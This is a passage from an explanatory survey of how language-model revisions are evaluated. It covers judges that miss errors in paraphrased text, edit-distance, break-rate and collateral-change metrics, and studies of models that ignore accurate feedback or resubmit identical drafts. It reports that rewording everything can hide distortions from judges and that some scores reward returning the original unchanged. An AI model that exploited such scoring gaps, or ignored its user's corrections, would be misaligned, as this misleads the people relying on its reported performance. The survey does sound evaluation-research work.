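Only three of the eight comparisons in the experiment met the standards Kaliutau had set beforehand, mostly because too many answers were missing. This is not a strong reason to doubt the effects, since they would point the same way whatever the missing answers had been. A larger problem is that the rewrites often changed something else too. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible second change of meaning in 20. The judges therefore had more reason to reject the rewrites than the bare edits, which makes the extra approvals worse. But it also means the result measures the effect of the whole rewrite, not of rewording alone.

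It is still uncertain whether the checklist makes judges reject harmless passages. A judge that rejected every paraphrase would also score perfectly on the altered passages, and the only harmless passages in the test were those with an added heading. GLM accepted 74 of 78 of these without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, so the checklist may have made that judge too strict. Kaliutau suggests testing it on full paraphrases that preserve the meaning. The four judges are fairly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

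### Scoring heavily rewritten revisions

If judges miss more errors in rewritten text, a model that rewrites everything will seem to make fewer errors than it does. Suppose two models each distort a claim in 20 out of 100 revisions. The first changes only the lines it has to, while the second rewords the whole text. A judge that missed errors as often as DeepSeek did in the experiment would catch about 17 of the first model's errors and only four of the second's, so the second model would get a better score.

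This also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their judge treats paraphrased text no differently. They based it on finding similar agreement on originals and revisions, but their sample could not have included any break that the judge missed because of paraphrasing.

Scoring one criterion at a time may help judges catch small changes in meaning. Kaliutau's judges had to decide whether a whole passage kept its meaning, so they could dismiss a change as minor. That is much harder to do with a criterion such as "the notice gives the monthly fee as £24". But this helps only with details that are written into the criterion. If the criterion is only that the notice mentions the fee, a notice that gives it as £42 will pass. And a rubric is unlikely to have a separate entry for every "often" and "roughly" in a long report.

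A line-by-line comparison becomes less useful as more of the text is rewritten. In Kaliutau's rewrites, typically only about a fifth of the wording outside the altered sentence still matched the original, so a comparison would mark nearly everything as changed. In his earlier experiment with 40 passages, the checklist reduced false approvals more than any other aid he tried, including word-by-word comparisons. Quoting only the revision doesn't help much either, because a sentence like "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" looks fine unless the reader also sees the original. Kaliutau recommends putting the original wording beside the new sentence where accuracy matters.

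Researchers can also measure the problem directly by planting altered claims in some of the revisions before the judge grades them. If they count the misses separately for light and heavy rewrites, they will know whether it is fair to compare the two. They would also need to include sound rewrites, to check that the judge isn't catching the errors just by rejecting everything that has changed.

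## Measuring changes that the critique did not ask for

Model judges miss more errors when a revision rewords everything around them, so researchers also need ways to measure the rewording itself. They can calculate how much of the text changed, or check which requirements the original met but the revision no longer meets. They can also mark the passages the critique gives the model a reason to change, and count the changes everywhere else.

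The table applies these measures to the leisure centre's notice. The manager's three points concern sentences 2, 4 and 6. For this example, the rubric contains one fact from each of the other five sentences, such as the £24 fee.

| What the model sends back | Critique points satisfied | Sentences changed | Facts lost | Changes outside sentences 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same notice | 0/3 | 0/8 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
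| All three fixes, and nothing else new | 3/3 | 3/8 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| All three fixes, but the fee now reads £42 | 3/3 | 4/8 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| All three fixes, with the other five sentences reworded | 3/3 | 8/8 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| The same rewording, but the fee now reads £42 | 3/3 | 8/8 | 1/5 | 5/5 |

The unchanged notice gets the best possible score in every column except the first. In the last two rows, only the count of lost facts shows that one of the rewordings garbled the fee. But that count is the same for both notices with the wrong fee, even though the manager has far more to check in one of them.

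### How much of the text changed

The usual measure of size is *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Zhu and colleagues count these edits in tokens, which in code are units such as names, operators and brackets. Renaming a variable therefore costs the same whether the new name is long or short. They ignore comments and formatting, and divide by the length of the longer version:

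d(X, Y) = token edits that turn X into Y / tokens in the longer of X and Y

Even a perfect repair changes something, so they subtract the size of the smallest fix. If C is the faulty code, G the smallest fix and M the model's version, the *excess edit distance* is:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose C and G each have 100 tokens and differ in one, so d(G, C) is 1/100, or 0.01. The model substitutes 5 tokens and inserts 60, so its version has 160 tokens. Then d(M, C) is 65/160, or 0.406, and E is about 0.396. If the model had inserted 600 tokens, d(M, C) would be 605/700, or 0.864. Inserting ten times as many tokens only about doubles the distance, because dividing by the longer version's length keeps it from exceeding 1.

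The researchers put the bugs into working programs themselves, so they treat undoing a bug as the smallest fix and use it as the reference. A model sometimes finds a shorter repair, though, which makes E negative. After one kind of extra training, a model changed fewer tokens than the reference fix in 21.3% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar bugs.

For prose, there is rarely a known smallest fix. If a reviewer calls an argument unconvincing, nobody can say how few words would make it convincing. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) therefore compares a rewritten document only with its original, using several measures:

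- **Word edit rate:** the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the original.
- **Preservation:** the share of the original that survives word for word.
- **Expansion:** the length of the new version divided by the length of the original.
- **Clicks:** the number of separate blocks of new or replaced text, each of which a reviewer would have to approve.

If we treat the tokens in the 160-token revision above as words, it has a word edit rate of 65%, preservation of 95% and an expansion of 1.6. One could accurately say either that the model kept 95% of the text or that its edits amounted to 65% of the original's length. According to the paper, a lower edit rate isn't always better, because a good revision may rewrite much of a document.

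A short patch can also make code harder to follow. To detect this, Zhu and colleagues use *cognitive complexity*, a score that rises with each branch or loop and rises more when one is nested inside another. They subtract the score of the smallest fix from the score of the model's version. If the smallest fix scores 4 and the model's extra checks bring its version to 7, the added complexity is 3.

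### Whether developers agree with the scores

Zhu and colleagues tested both metrics against the judgments of three developers with five to ten years of experience. Each developer compared the same 100 pairs of repairs. The repairs in a pair fixed the same program and passed the same tests, and the developers did not see the model names or the scores. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. The table shows how often the majority chose the repair with the lower score.

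| Metric | Easier to review | More faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 94.8% (kappa 0.897) | 96.9% (kappa 0.939) |
| Added cognitive complexity | 72.7% (kappa 0.455) | 69.2% (kappa 0.386) |

These figures leave out pairs that most developers judged a tie and pairs with no majority verdict. For cognitive complexity, they also leave out pairs with equal scores. The developers mostly agreed, and were unanimous on ease of review for 77 pairs and on faithfulness for 89.

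The result for faithfulness is not very surprising, since a repair that changes fewer tokens almost by definition preserves more of the original. The result for ease of review is more useful, because a short patch could have been hard to understand. Cognitive complexity did better than chance, but not well enough to replace edit distance.

The test is stronger evidence for using edit distance in general than for subtracting the smallest fix. Both repairs in a pair start from the same faulty program, so d(G, C) is the same for both and has no effect on which one scores lower. The study therefore can't show whether an excess of 0.2 in one program is as bad as an excess of 0.2 in another.

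A large excess distance doesn't prove that the extra edits were unnecessary. In a separate audit, one person examined 100 correct repairs with high excess distances. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear. Treating a high excess distance as over-editing would therefore misclassify about one in six of the clear cases.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Zhu and colleagues compared their measure with one based on CodeBLEU, a similarity score that relies partly on matching sequences of tokens. In two of their examples, one model made a small repair but renamed some nearby variables, while another rewrote whole statements. The rewrite scored better on CodeBLEU because it left long stretches of code unchanged, whereas the new variable names interrupted many matching sequences.

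### Small edits that do harm

Edit distance is a poor measure of how much damage a change does. Replacing £24 with £42 changes one of the notice's 68 words, a distance of about 0.015. Replacing the last sentence with "Any queries? Our reception team will gladly help" misleads nobody, but it changes eight words, so the distance is eight times as large.

*MindCopilot* (2026) gives the example of a temperature that changes from 273 K to 298 K. Only two characters differ, but the first is the freezing point of water and the second is the temperature of a warm room. The researchers propose a distance measure that gives more weight to changes in facts, methods and causal claims. The changes in certainty and frequency that Kaliutau studied would be harder to score. Changing "some streams" to "all streams" alters no name or number, but it makes a claim about every stream in the area.

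Large edits may also leave the meaning unchanged. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) compares models correcting machine translations one segment at a time with models given the whole document as context. For one small model, the edit rate differed by up to 48 points between the two methods, but a score based on meaning hardly differed. The researchers concluded that most of the differences were in word order or phrasing.

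### Edits that fixed nothing

Tests can help to separate necessary edits from unnecessary ones. An early attempt was the ExcessCode score of Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, a set of 105 code-editing problems. It applies only to revisions that pass the tests:

ExcessCode = changed lines that no test runs / changed lines

The researchers wrote tests that run every line of their own solutions, so a line that the tests never run is probably unnecessary. If a model changes 20 lines and the tests never run 3 of them, its score is 0.15. But unnecessary code often runs too, so a model could rewrite an entire function and get a perfect score of 0 if the tests run every new line. The Python code in the paper also appears to divide by all the lines in the comparison, including unchanged ones, which would give the same three lines a lower score in a longer program.

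*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) scores the fixes one at a time. The researchers plant several independent bugs in a working program and record which lines fix each of them. To find out whether a model fixed a particular bug, they take the model's edits around that bug, apply the recorded fixes for all the others, and run the tests. A model can therefore get credit for one good fix even if its program as a whole still fails. In the simplest version, the two scores are:

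edit-level precision = lines needed to fix the bugs that the model fixed / lines the model edited

bug-level recall = bugs the model fixed / bugs planted

If a program has three one-line bugs and the model edits 12 lines, fixing two of the bugs, recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 2/12, or 17%.

The recorded fix may not be the only good one, so the benchmark allows a few extra lines for each bug. With a tolerance of two lines, the model gets credit for up to three lines per one-line bug, but only if the tests show that its fix needs them. If one of the two fixes in the example needed three lines, precision would rise to (3 + 1)/12, or 33%.

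If each bug is a critique point, recall is the same as adherence. Precision is harder to interpret because it also falls when the model edits the right line in the wrong way. For example, a model that changes only the three faulty lines but gets one wrong has a precision of 67%.

Experienced Python programmers rated patches from 1 to 5 for how targeted they were, and their ratings tracked precision fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers also inspected 240 examples for scoring mistakes. Where a patch passed all the tests but lost marks for precision, 13.7% of the edits were correct but longer than necessary, and another 1.9% fixed real bugs in the benchmark's own solutions.

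Heavy rewriting can distort recall too. In 16.5% of the passing cases, recall was below 100%. Most of these programs (70%) worked, but the model had restructured the code so much that the scoring method couldn't match its edits to the bugs. A model can also fix every planted bug, score 100% and still break the program with an edit elsewhere, because recall tests each fix separately. This happened in 39.2% of the failed programs that contained some correct edits.

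### What the revision lost

Tests detect lost functions, but a report has no tests, so Chen and colleagues compare the scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 that each rubric criterion gets before and after the revision. From these they calculate the *break rate*:

break rate = previously met criteria whose score fell / previously met criteria

A criterion counts as previously met if the original scored above 0 on it, so partial coverage is enough. The researchers also calculate *coverage*, an overall score for each version:

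coverage = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, and the original draft fully meets 12 and completely misses the other eight. A user asks the model to cover one of the missing topics. The revision covers it but drops three topics that the original covered.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 1/1 | 100% |
| Break rate | 3/12 | 25% |
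| Coverage before | 12/20 | 60% |
| Coverage after | (12 + 1 − 3)/20 | 50% |

The model did everything the user asked, and coverage fell by 10 percentage points.

The break rate doesn't show how serious each loss was. If the three topics had still been partly covered instead of disappearing, the break rate would still have been 25%, but coverage would have fallen by only 2.5 points, to 57.5%. The break rate also leaves out the weights, so losing a minor detail counts as much as losing the main finding. With coverage, gains can cancel out losses, so a revision that adds three topics and drops three others of equal weight has the same coverage as before.

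Some rubrics also include criteria with negative weights for things a report should avoid, such as a common misconception. For these criteria, the break rate counts a rise in the score as a break, because the revision has introduced the mistake or made it more prominent. The denominator of coverage includes only the positive weights, because a negative criterion can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

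The break rate doesn't measure two kinds of collateral change. No score falls if the model deletes something useful that the rubric doesn't list, or if it adds pages of padding but keeps the original content. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't penalise excessive length. One agent's reports averaged about 9,450 tokens, roughly twice as many as the others', and the researchers think this partly explains its higher coverage.

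The break rate can also overstate the damage done by a revision. If a user asks the model to cut a section, the revision will fail the criteria that depended on that section, even though the model did as it was told. A grader has to exclude those criteria before calculating the rate.

### Changes outside the permitted passages

Instead of listing what must survive, researchers can mark where the model is allowed to make changes. The basic score is then:

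collateral share = changed units outside the permitted passages / all units outside them

A unit can be a sentence, a line of code or a field in a form. The method works best when the critique identifies the place to change. *ContractRL* (2026) concerns models that repair faulty tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other programs. A checker's error message points to a particular field, and a change to any other field counts as a collateral edit. This depends on the checker pointing to the right field. In tests where it pointed to the wrong one, the models still made no collateral edits, but their success rate was 78%, compared with 95% when it pointed to the right one.

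On a web page, the risk is often that the model changes every element of the same kind. *LiveWorkspace* (2026) counts an edit as a success only if the model changed the target and none of the similar elements. It scores the damage separately:

instance preservation = 1 − (other similar elements changed / other similar elements)

Suppose a page has ten "Buy" buttons and the model is asked to make the third one green. If it turns all ten green, the edit fails and preservation is 0. If it turns only the third and fourth green, the edit still fails, but preservation is 1 − 1/9, or 89%, because one of the other nine buttons changed. A second preservation score measures changes to the text, colour or position of all the other elements on the page.

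Prose is harder because a correction may require related changes far from the passage that the critique mentions. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. The model has to change both the number and the sentences elsewhere that call the dataset "medium-scale" or mention "a few hundred items". A metric that permitted changes only to passages containing the number 215 would penalize a model for making all the necessary corrections and give a perfect score to one that left the paper contradicting itself.

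Kruthof had a model search 199 recent papers about language datasets and benchmarks for descriptions that depend on a number in this way. The model found them in 74 papers (37.2%).

Kruthof therefore sorts the sentences into those that state the changed fact, those that depend on it and those that have nothing to do with it. Each group has its own score:

- **Local edit success:** the share of sentences stating the fact that the model updated correctly.
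- **Edit-ripple adherence:** the share of dependent sentences that it updated correctly.
- **Collateral damage rate:** the share of unrelated sentences that it damaged.

The middle score matters because models often miss these updates. Even the best system failed to correct about 30% of the sentences that depended on the fact but did not repeat the number or its usual label.

A model judge decides whether each unrelated sentence has been damaged, and harmless rewording doesn't count. The revising model could therefore harmlessly reword every unrelated sentence and still have a collateral damage rate of 0. Accounting for the extra reading these changes create would require also measuring how much text changed. In 60 test cases, the judge distinguished damage from harmless changes 95% of the time. It was less reliable at grading severity, with 70% of its detailed labels correct.

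Kruthof knows which sentences depend on which facts because a program generated the papers from a list of facts and recorded the links. With a real paper, someone would have to work out the links by hand. They are again easier to identify in structured data. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) uses files such as invoices and project schedules, where one change may require others. It compares the model's edits with a complete set of correct ones and counts necessary edits that the model missed, unnecessary edits, and necessary edits with the wrong value. On an invoice, the model might change the quantity but not the total, change the delivery address for no reason, or update the total incorrectly.

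Another way to set the boundaries is to look at what a person changed. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) took 200 edits that people had made to abstracts and asked models to improve the same text. Some instructions told the model to stay within the scope of the human edit, whether that was a word, a phrase or at least a sentence. With those instructions, the models' edits were narrower but still wider than the people's.

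The narrower edits also did less to improve the weakest abstracts. So a person's edit is a useful guide to scope, but going beyond it isn't always a mistake. When a critique is as broad as "this paragraph is confusing", two careful editors might disagree about which sentences it allows a model to change. Researchers should decide this before they see the revisions, or they may end up defining the scope to fit whatever the model did.

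### Scores that reward doing nothing

A model can avoid all collateral change by returning the original. In the earlier code example, this gives an excess edit distance of −0.01, which is better than the perfect fix's score of 0. The break rate and collateral damage rate are both 0.

Comparing the revision with a good reference version doesn't solve the problem, because a text with no corrections can still score well. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva et al., 2025) cites an earlier test in which models had to update facts in a text. A program that copied the old text unchanged scored 77.4 on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap. Most of the words in a corrected text were already in the original, so the copy matches them. If the date were the only thing wrong with the leisure centre's notice, the unchanged version would match the corrected one on 67 of its 68 words.

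Gruzinov and colleagues argue that an unchanged output should score 0. Their method aligns the original, the reference and the model's revision, removes what all three share, and compares the rest. In the notice example, only the date remains, and it is wrong in the unchanged version. On a set of bug-fixing problems, their score correlated more closely with test results than other similarity scores did. The score still requires a reference, and a model that solves the problem differently from every reference may score lower as a result.

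A simple precaution is to score some deliberately useless outputs before testing any models, to check that the metric distinguishes them from good ones. Kruthof scored the unchanged paper, an empty document, papers with only some of the necessary edits, and papers with vague qualifications in place of real changes. None of them earned undeserved credit for updating the dependent sentences. A script that changed only the sentences directly stating the fact scored 4% on edit-ripple adherence, compared with 75% for a script that replaced the old value throughout the paper.

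Combining adherence and preservation into one number can rank a working repair below a failing one. Zhu and colleagues combine them when they train models to make smaller edits. A repair that fails the tests gets a reward of −0.2, and one that passes gets 0.1 − E, where E is its excess. This penalizes returning the faulty code unchanged. But the 160-token repair from earlier, which works and has an excess of 0.396, gets about −0.30, less than a repair that fails.

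A single score that subtracts a penalty for unnecessary edits may be a sensible way to discourage large rewrites during training. But it would be misleading as a report on what a model did, because a low total could come from either a broken program or a bloated one. How much unnecessary editing is as bad as a failure depends on who has to read the result, so evaluations should report adherence and preservation separately and let readers decide. A user who sees "100% adherence, 25% break rate" knows to check the rest of a revised report before sending it out.

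Researchers should also calculate the two figures from the same revisions, or at least state where the sets differ. Zhu and colleagues calculate excess edit distance only for repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for leaving the code unchanged. One of their trained models had an average excess close to zero on unfamiliar bugs, but it repaired only 45.8% of the programs. The average excludes its edits to the other 54.2%.

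## Ignored critiques and unchanged outputs in controlled experiments

A revision may leave a problem in place because the critique was wrong or too vague to act on. To rule this out, some researchers supply critiques that are correct, or as close to correct as they can make them, so that any remaining failure should come from the revising model.

### Feedback from a model with the answer key

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers. A solver model attempts a question. If it gets the answer wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the attempt alongside the correct answer, and for some tasks a full worked solution, then explains what went wrong. The solver tries again with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to ten rounds. It doesn't revisit correct answers, so accuracy can't fall.

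To keep the feedback from giving the answer away, a program replaces every instance of the correct answer with "[masked]". In the ordinary multiplication task, the program also hides the partial products, because otherwise the solver would only have to add them up.

The nine tasks were two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the science test GPQA), and the multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and in base 16. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

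Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The content of the feedback clearly helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when the feedback included explanations, 26.7 percentage points (about eight of the 30 problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues compare each solver with a *target accuracy*, which is what an ideal solver would reach if it used all the feedback it got. The target can be below 100% because some of the feedback is bad. The paper doesn't give a formula, but it refers readers to its analysis of why questions stayed unsolved, which suggests this one:

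target accuracy = final accuracy + share of all questions left unsolved because the solver didn't use good feedback

Suppose a solver ends with 80 out of 100 questions right, and a judge attributes 15 of the 20 errors to the solver and five to the feedback. The target is then 95%, and the solver falls 15 points short. If the researchers calculated the target this way, the shortfall isn't independent evidence of resistance, because it depends on the same labels.

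Even the best solvers ended 15–25% below the target on AIME, or about five to seven problems, and 3–8% below it on GPQA. OpenAI's o4-mini then labelled the questions that the two Claude solvers never got right. The table shows the share it attributed to *feedback resistance*, the solver's failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
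|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

The only check on these labels is raw agreement with human annotators. The highest percentages also come from very few questions, and the 85.7% for GPQA could be six out of seven.

### Unable or unresponsive

A solver that gives a wrong final answer may have ignored the advice, or it may have tried to follow it and failed. The instructions to the judge, o4-mini, don't separate these cases, since they describe "not following feedback" only as a failure to incorporate it properly. The judge could also label a problem as too complicated for the model, but it seldom did, since all the labels other than resistance and bad feedback together accounted for at most 7.4% of failures on any task.

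Solvers seem to fail at base-16 multiplication because they are unable to do the arithmetic. The program left the partial products in the feedback and masked only the final sum, so the solver mostly just had to add long numbers in an unfamiliar notation. Yet no solver got more than 20% right after ten rounds. A solver could accept all of the feedback and still add incorrectly.

The multiple-choice results are harder to explain by a lack of scientific knowledge. A solver that knows nothing about the subject will still get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt if it never repeats a rejected answer. But the solvers often returned to the same one or two options, so they were also failing to act on being told that an answer was wrong.

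Some of the feedback was less clear than Jiang and colleagues assumed in their design. One question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties of it. The feedback, which wasn't allowed to name the right option, was a long instruction to think about which cereal came first. Scout chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance, but people usually credit Borlaug's wheat with starting the Green Revolution, so the answer key, and the feedback based on it, may be wrong.

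The researchers also tried to help the two Llama 4 models correct their wrong answers. First they slightly raised the *temperature* each round, which makes a model's output more random. The answers became more varied, but accuracy barely improved. Then they had the solver write 25 answers per round and chose one at random from those it hadn't already given. If all 25 repeated rejected answers, they picked one anyway. Accuracy improved more with this method but still fell short of the target on every task they tested.

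On multiple-choice questions, this method would help even a solver that never read the feedback, because it lets the solver guess by elimination. The remaining failures are therefore surprising. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so a solver that was still wrong after ten rounds must have written 25 answers in most rounds without once choosing the option it hadn't tried, unless some of its answers were unreadable.

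### Confidence and other explanations

Jiang and colleagues found little support for several obvious causes of this resistance. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about popular subjects, which it had probably seen more often in training. Harder multiplication problems didn't consistently produce more resistance than easier ones. The failures also didn't come from a fixed set of impossible questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two.

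Their position on confidence changed. The preprint's abstract lists overconfidence among the causes they ruled out, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Jiang and colleagues report that confidence predicts resistance. The difference seems to come from how they measured it. The average probability of the words in a solver's first answer was a good guide to whether that answer was right, but a poor guide to whether feedback would help. The later measure, *semantic entropy*, is based on how much a solver's answers vary when it answers the same question many times:

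H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each distinct final answer, estimated from 50 samples. The entropy H is 0 if all 50 samples agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. The solvers corrected almost none of their initial errors where entropy was lowest, and roughly 40–80% where it was highest.

Low entropy explains less than it seems to, because according to the paper's description, the solver wrote the 50 samples after reading the feedback. If it still gives the same wrong answer nearly every time at that point, low entropy is close to being the same thing as resistance. Asking the solvers directly didn't explain the resistance either. They said they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time, but then often repeated the mistake.

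### Requests that a program can check

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoid much of this uncertainty by having a program write the feedback. (A different team wrote *Feedback Friction*.) The program checks each draft against fixed rules and reports every rule the draft still breaks. The same rules decide whether the draft succeeds, so the feedback can't be wrong or incomplete.

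The tasks come in three families, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length:** the text must have a given number of words and keep three to five specified words or phrases. The feedback gives the current count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and anything missing.
- **Lexical:** specified words must appear somewhere in the text, at given positions or at the ends of sentences, sometimes with a set number of words or sentences.
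- **Compositional:** the text must have a given number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a length range.

The researchers tested 19 models. Each wrote its own first draft and then had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once. Average success rates across the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0%. The table shows seven of the models.

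| Model | Exact length, first draft | After one revision | After eight | Lexical, after eight | Compositional, after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
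| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The strongest models can therefore follow this kind of feedback almost perfectly if they get enough attempts, but they often fail on the first. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed about 29% of the exact-length drafts that needed correcting on its first revision, and Claude Opus 5 fixed about 38%. A user who asks for a 200-word summary and gives up after one correction will get much worse results than those in the final columns.

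Model size and age did not predict the other results well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus and far ahead of Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because the researchers turned off reasoning mode wherever they could in the models they ran themselves, and Qwen3 might count words better with it on.

The exact-length rules protect only the required words and phrases, so a revision can score high even if the rest of the text gets worse. In a later check, the researchers also required that neighbouring sentences not contradict each other more than before, as measured automatically. Success for Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 88% to 42.1%. The extra rule was strict, since any increase counted as a failure, but the drop suggests that hitting the word count often made the text less coherent.

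### Two models, one draft

A model might do badly at revision because it starts from a worse draft. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts on 240 exact-length cases. The table shows how often each model succeeded. A dash marks pairings outside the comparison.

| Who wrote the draft | Revised by Llama 3.1 8B | Revised by Gemma 2 9B | Revised by Qwen3 14B | Revised by GLM-4 9B |
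|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 17.1% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | – | 15.8% | – |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | – | – | 8.3% |

Llama did better with the other models' drafts than with its own, and the other models improved only slightly when they started from Llama's drafts. So the quality of the first draft explains very little of the gap. The task and the feedback were the same, so the remaining explanation is the way each model revises.

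This also partly answers the objection to *Feedback Friction*. Removing 20 words takes no specialist knowledge, and an 8-billion-parameter model managed this sort of task most of the time. But it requires counting, which language models do imperfectly, so a model that missed the target may have tried and miscounted. One has to look at what the model changed to see whether it tried.

### Twenty words too long

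Suppose a draft has 120 words and the target is 100. The program tells the model to remove 20 words, and the model removes eight. The error after a revision is simply the old error plus the change in length:

new error = 20 + (−8) = 12 words too long

The model moved in the right direction but not far enough. Other responses to the same message would be failures of a different kind.

| What the model does | Change in length | New error | Result |
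|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 20 words | −20 | 0 | Exact |
| Rewords a sentence at the same length | 0 | 20 too long | No action |
| Removes 8 words | −8 | 12 too long | Too little |
| Removes 30 words | −30 | 10 too short | Too much, but closer |
| Removes 45 words | −45 | 25 too short | Too much, and further off |
| Adds 5 words | +5 | 25 too long | Wrong direction |

A model that removes too few words can make up for it in later revisions. Its next instruction will be to remove 12 words. If it removes two fifths of the excess each time, the error shrinks from 20 words to 12 to about 7, and after eight revisions it would be a third of a word. A real model can only remove whole words, so it may get stuck just short of the target, but it will get close. A model that removes nothing will still be 20 words over after eight revisions.

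To measure these responses, the researchers kept the drafts fixed and changed only the target, so that the feedback asked for between 1 and 50 words more or fewer. They tested ten models or model versions on 24 texts, then repeated the test on another 48. Each model responded similarly to both sets. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time on the second set and left it unchanged 5.8% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so only 47.4% of the time and left the length unchanged 49.8% of the time. The larger Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything between removing 10 words and adding 20.

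Miscounting can't easily explain these cases. A model that tried to shorten a text but counted badly would usually still make it shorter. Here the length stayed exactly the same half the time, which looks more like the model didn't act on the request. It may still have reworded some sentences without shortening them.

Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to cut and added too few when asked to expand. Gemma 2 9B's typical response was close to the request in both directions, yet it succeeded on only 29.6% of the exact-length cases. When a model is asked to cut 20 words, its typical cut can be 20 even if individual cuts range from 15 to 25, but only a cut of exactly 20 counts as a success.

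Training a raw model to be an assistant has mixed effects on these habits. Llama 3.1 8B left the length unchanged in 46.2% of revisions before this training and 5.8% after. Qwen3 8B made the error larger less often after training (14.2% of revisions, down from 47.3%), partly because it more often left the length unchanged (49.8%, up from 35.9%). The comparison can't isolate the cause, since the versions may differ in more than one respect.

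### Returning to an earlier draft

In 84.8% of exact-length failures, 78.7% of lexical failures and 90.2% of compositional failures, the model at some point returned a draft identical to an earlier one. In about half or more of the failures in each family, the last three drafts were identical, even though the program had reported the problem each time. Yen and colleagues also found identical resubmissions in *Seq@K*.

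A model that had repeated itself in the first four revisions was much less likely to succeed in the last four. After adjusting for how far each draft was from its target and other factors, the researchers found that the odds of later success for models that had only repeated themselves were about 5% of the odds for models that had never done so. Repetition may be a sign of a hard case rather than a cause of failure, but it suggests that sending the same message again probably won't help.

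Allowing more revisions didn't help much either. The researchers let 144 of the failures continue for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B, while 19 ran out of room for more text.

The model may repeat itself because all its earlier drafts remain in the conversation. To test this, the researchers took 203 exact-length cases where a model had just repeated itself, 83 from Llama 3.1 8B and 120 from GLM-4 9B. They continued each case twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. The table shows the effect of removing the rest of the conversation.

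| | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next change is in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| Final success with full history | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Final success after deletion | 21.7% | 8.3% |

Deleting the history often broke the model's loop, but most cases still failed. Even Llama's gain in final success is uncertain, because it is barely statistically significant under one test and narrowly misses significance under another.

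On lexical and compositional tasks with three other models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. Depending on the model and the task, the share of next drafts that were new fell by as much as 60.6 points or rose by as much as 36.0. One reason is that if a model returns its original draft unchanged on the first revision, deleting the history gives it the same prompt again, with the same task, draft and feedback. The models in this test always chose the most probable next word, so they would be expected to return the same draft again. When the researchers left out these cases, some of the effects reversed.

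### Copying a failed attempt

An agent that uses tools also sees its earlier mistakes, because when it sends a faulty request to another program, the software running the agent usually adds both the request and the error message to the transcript before asking the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that the error message made them more likely to send the same request again, when it should have made them less likely to.

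He calculated how probable each model found a faulty request before it was made, and again after the failure was in the transcript:

corrective gain = log-probability before − log-probability after

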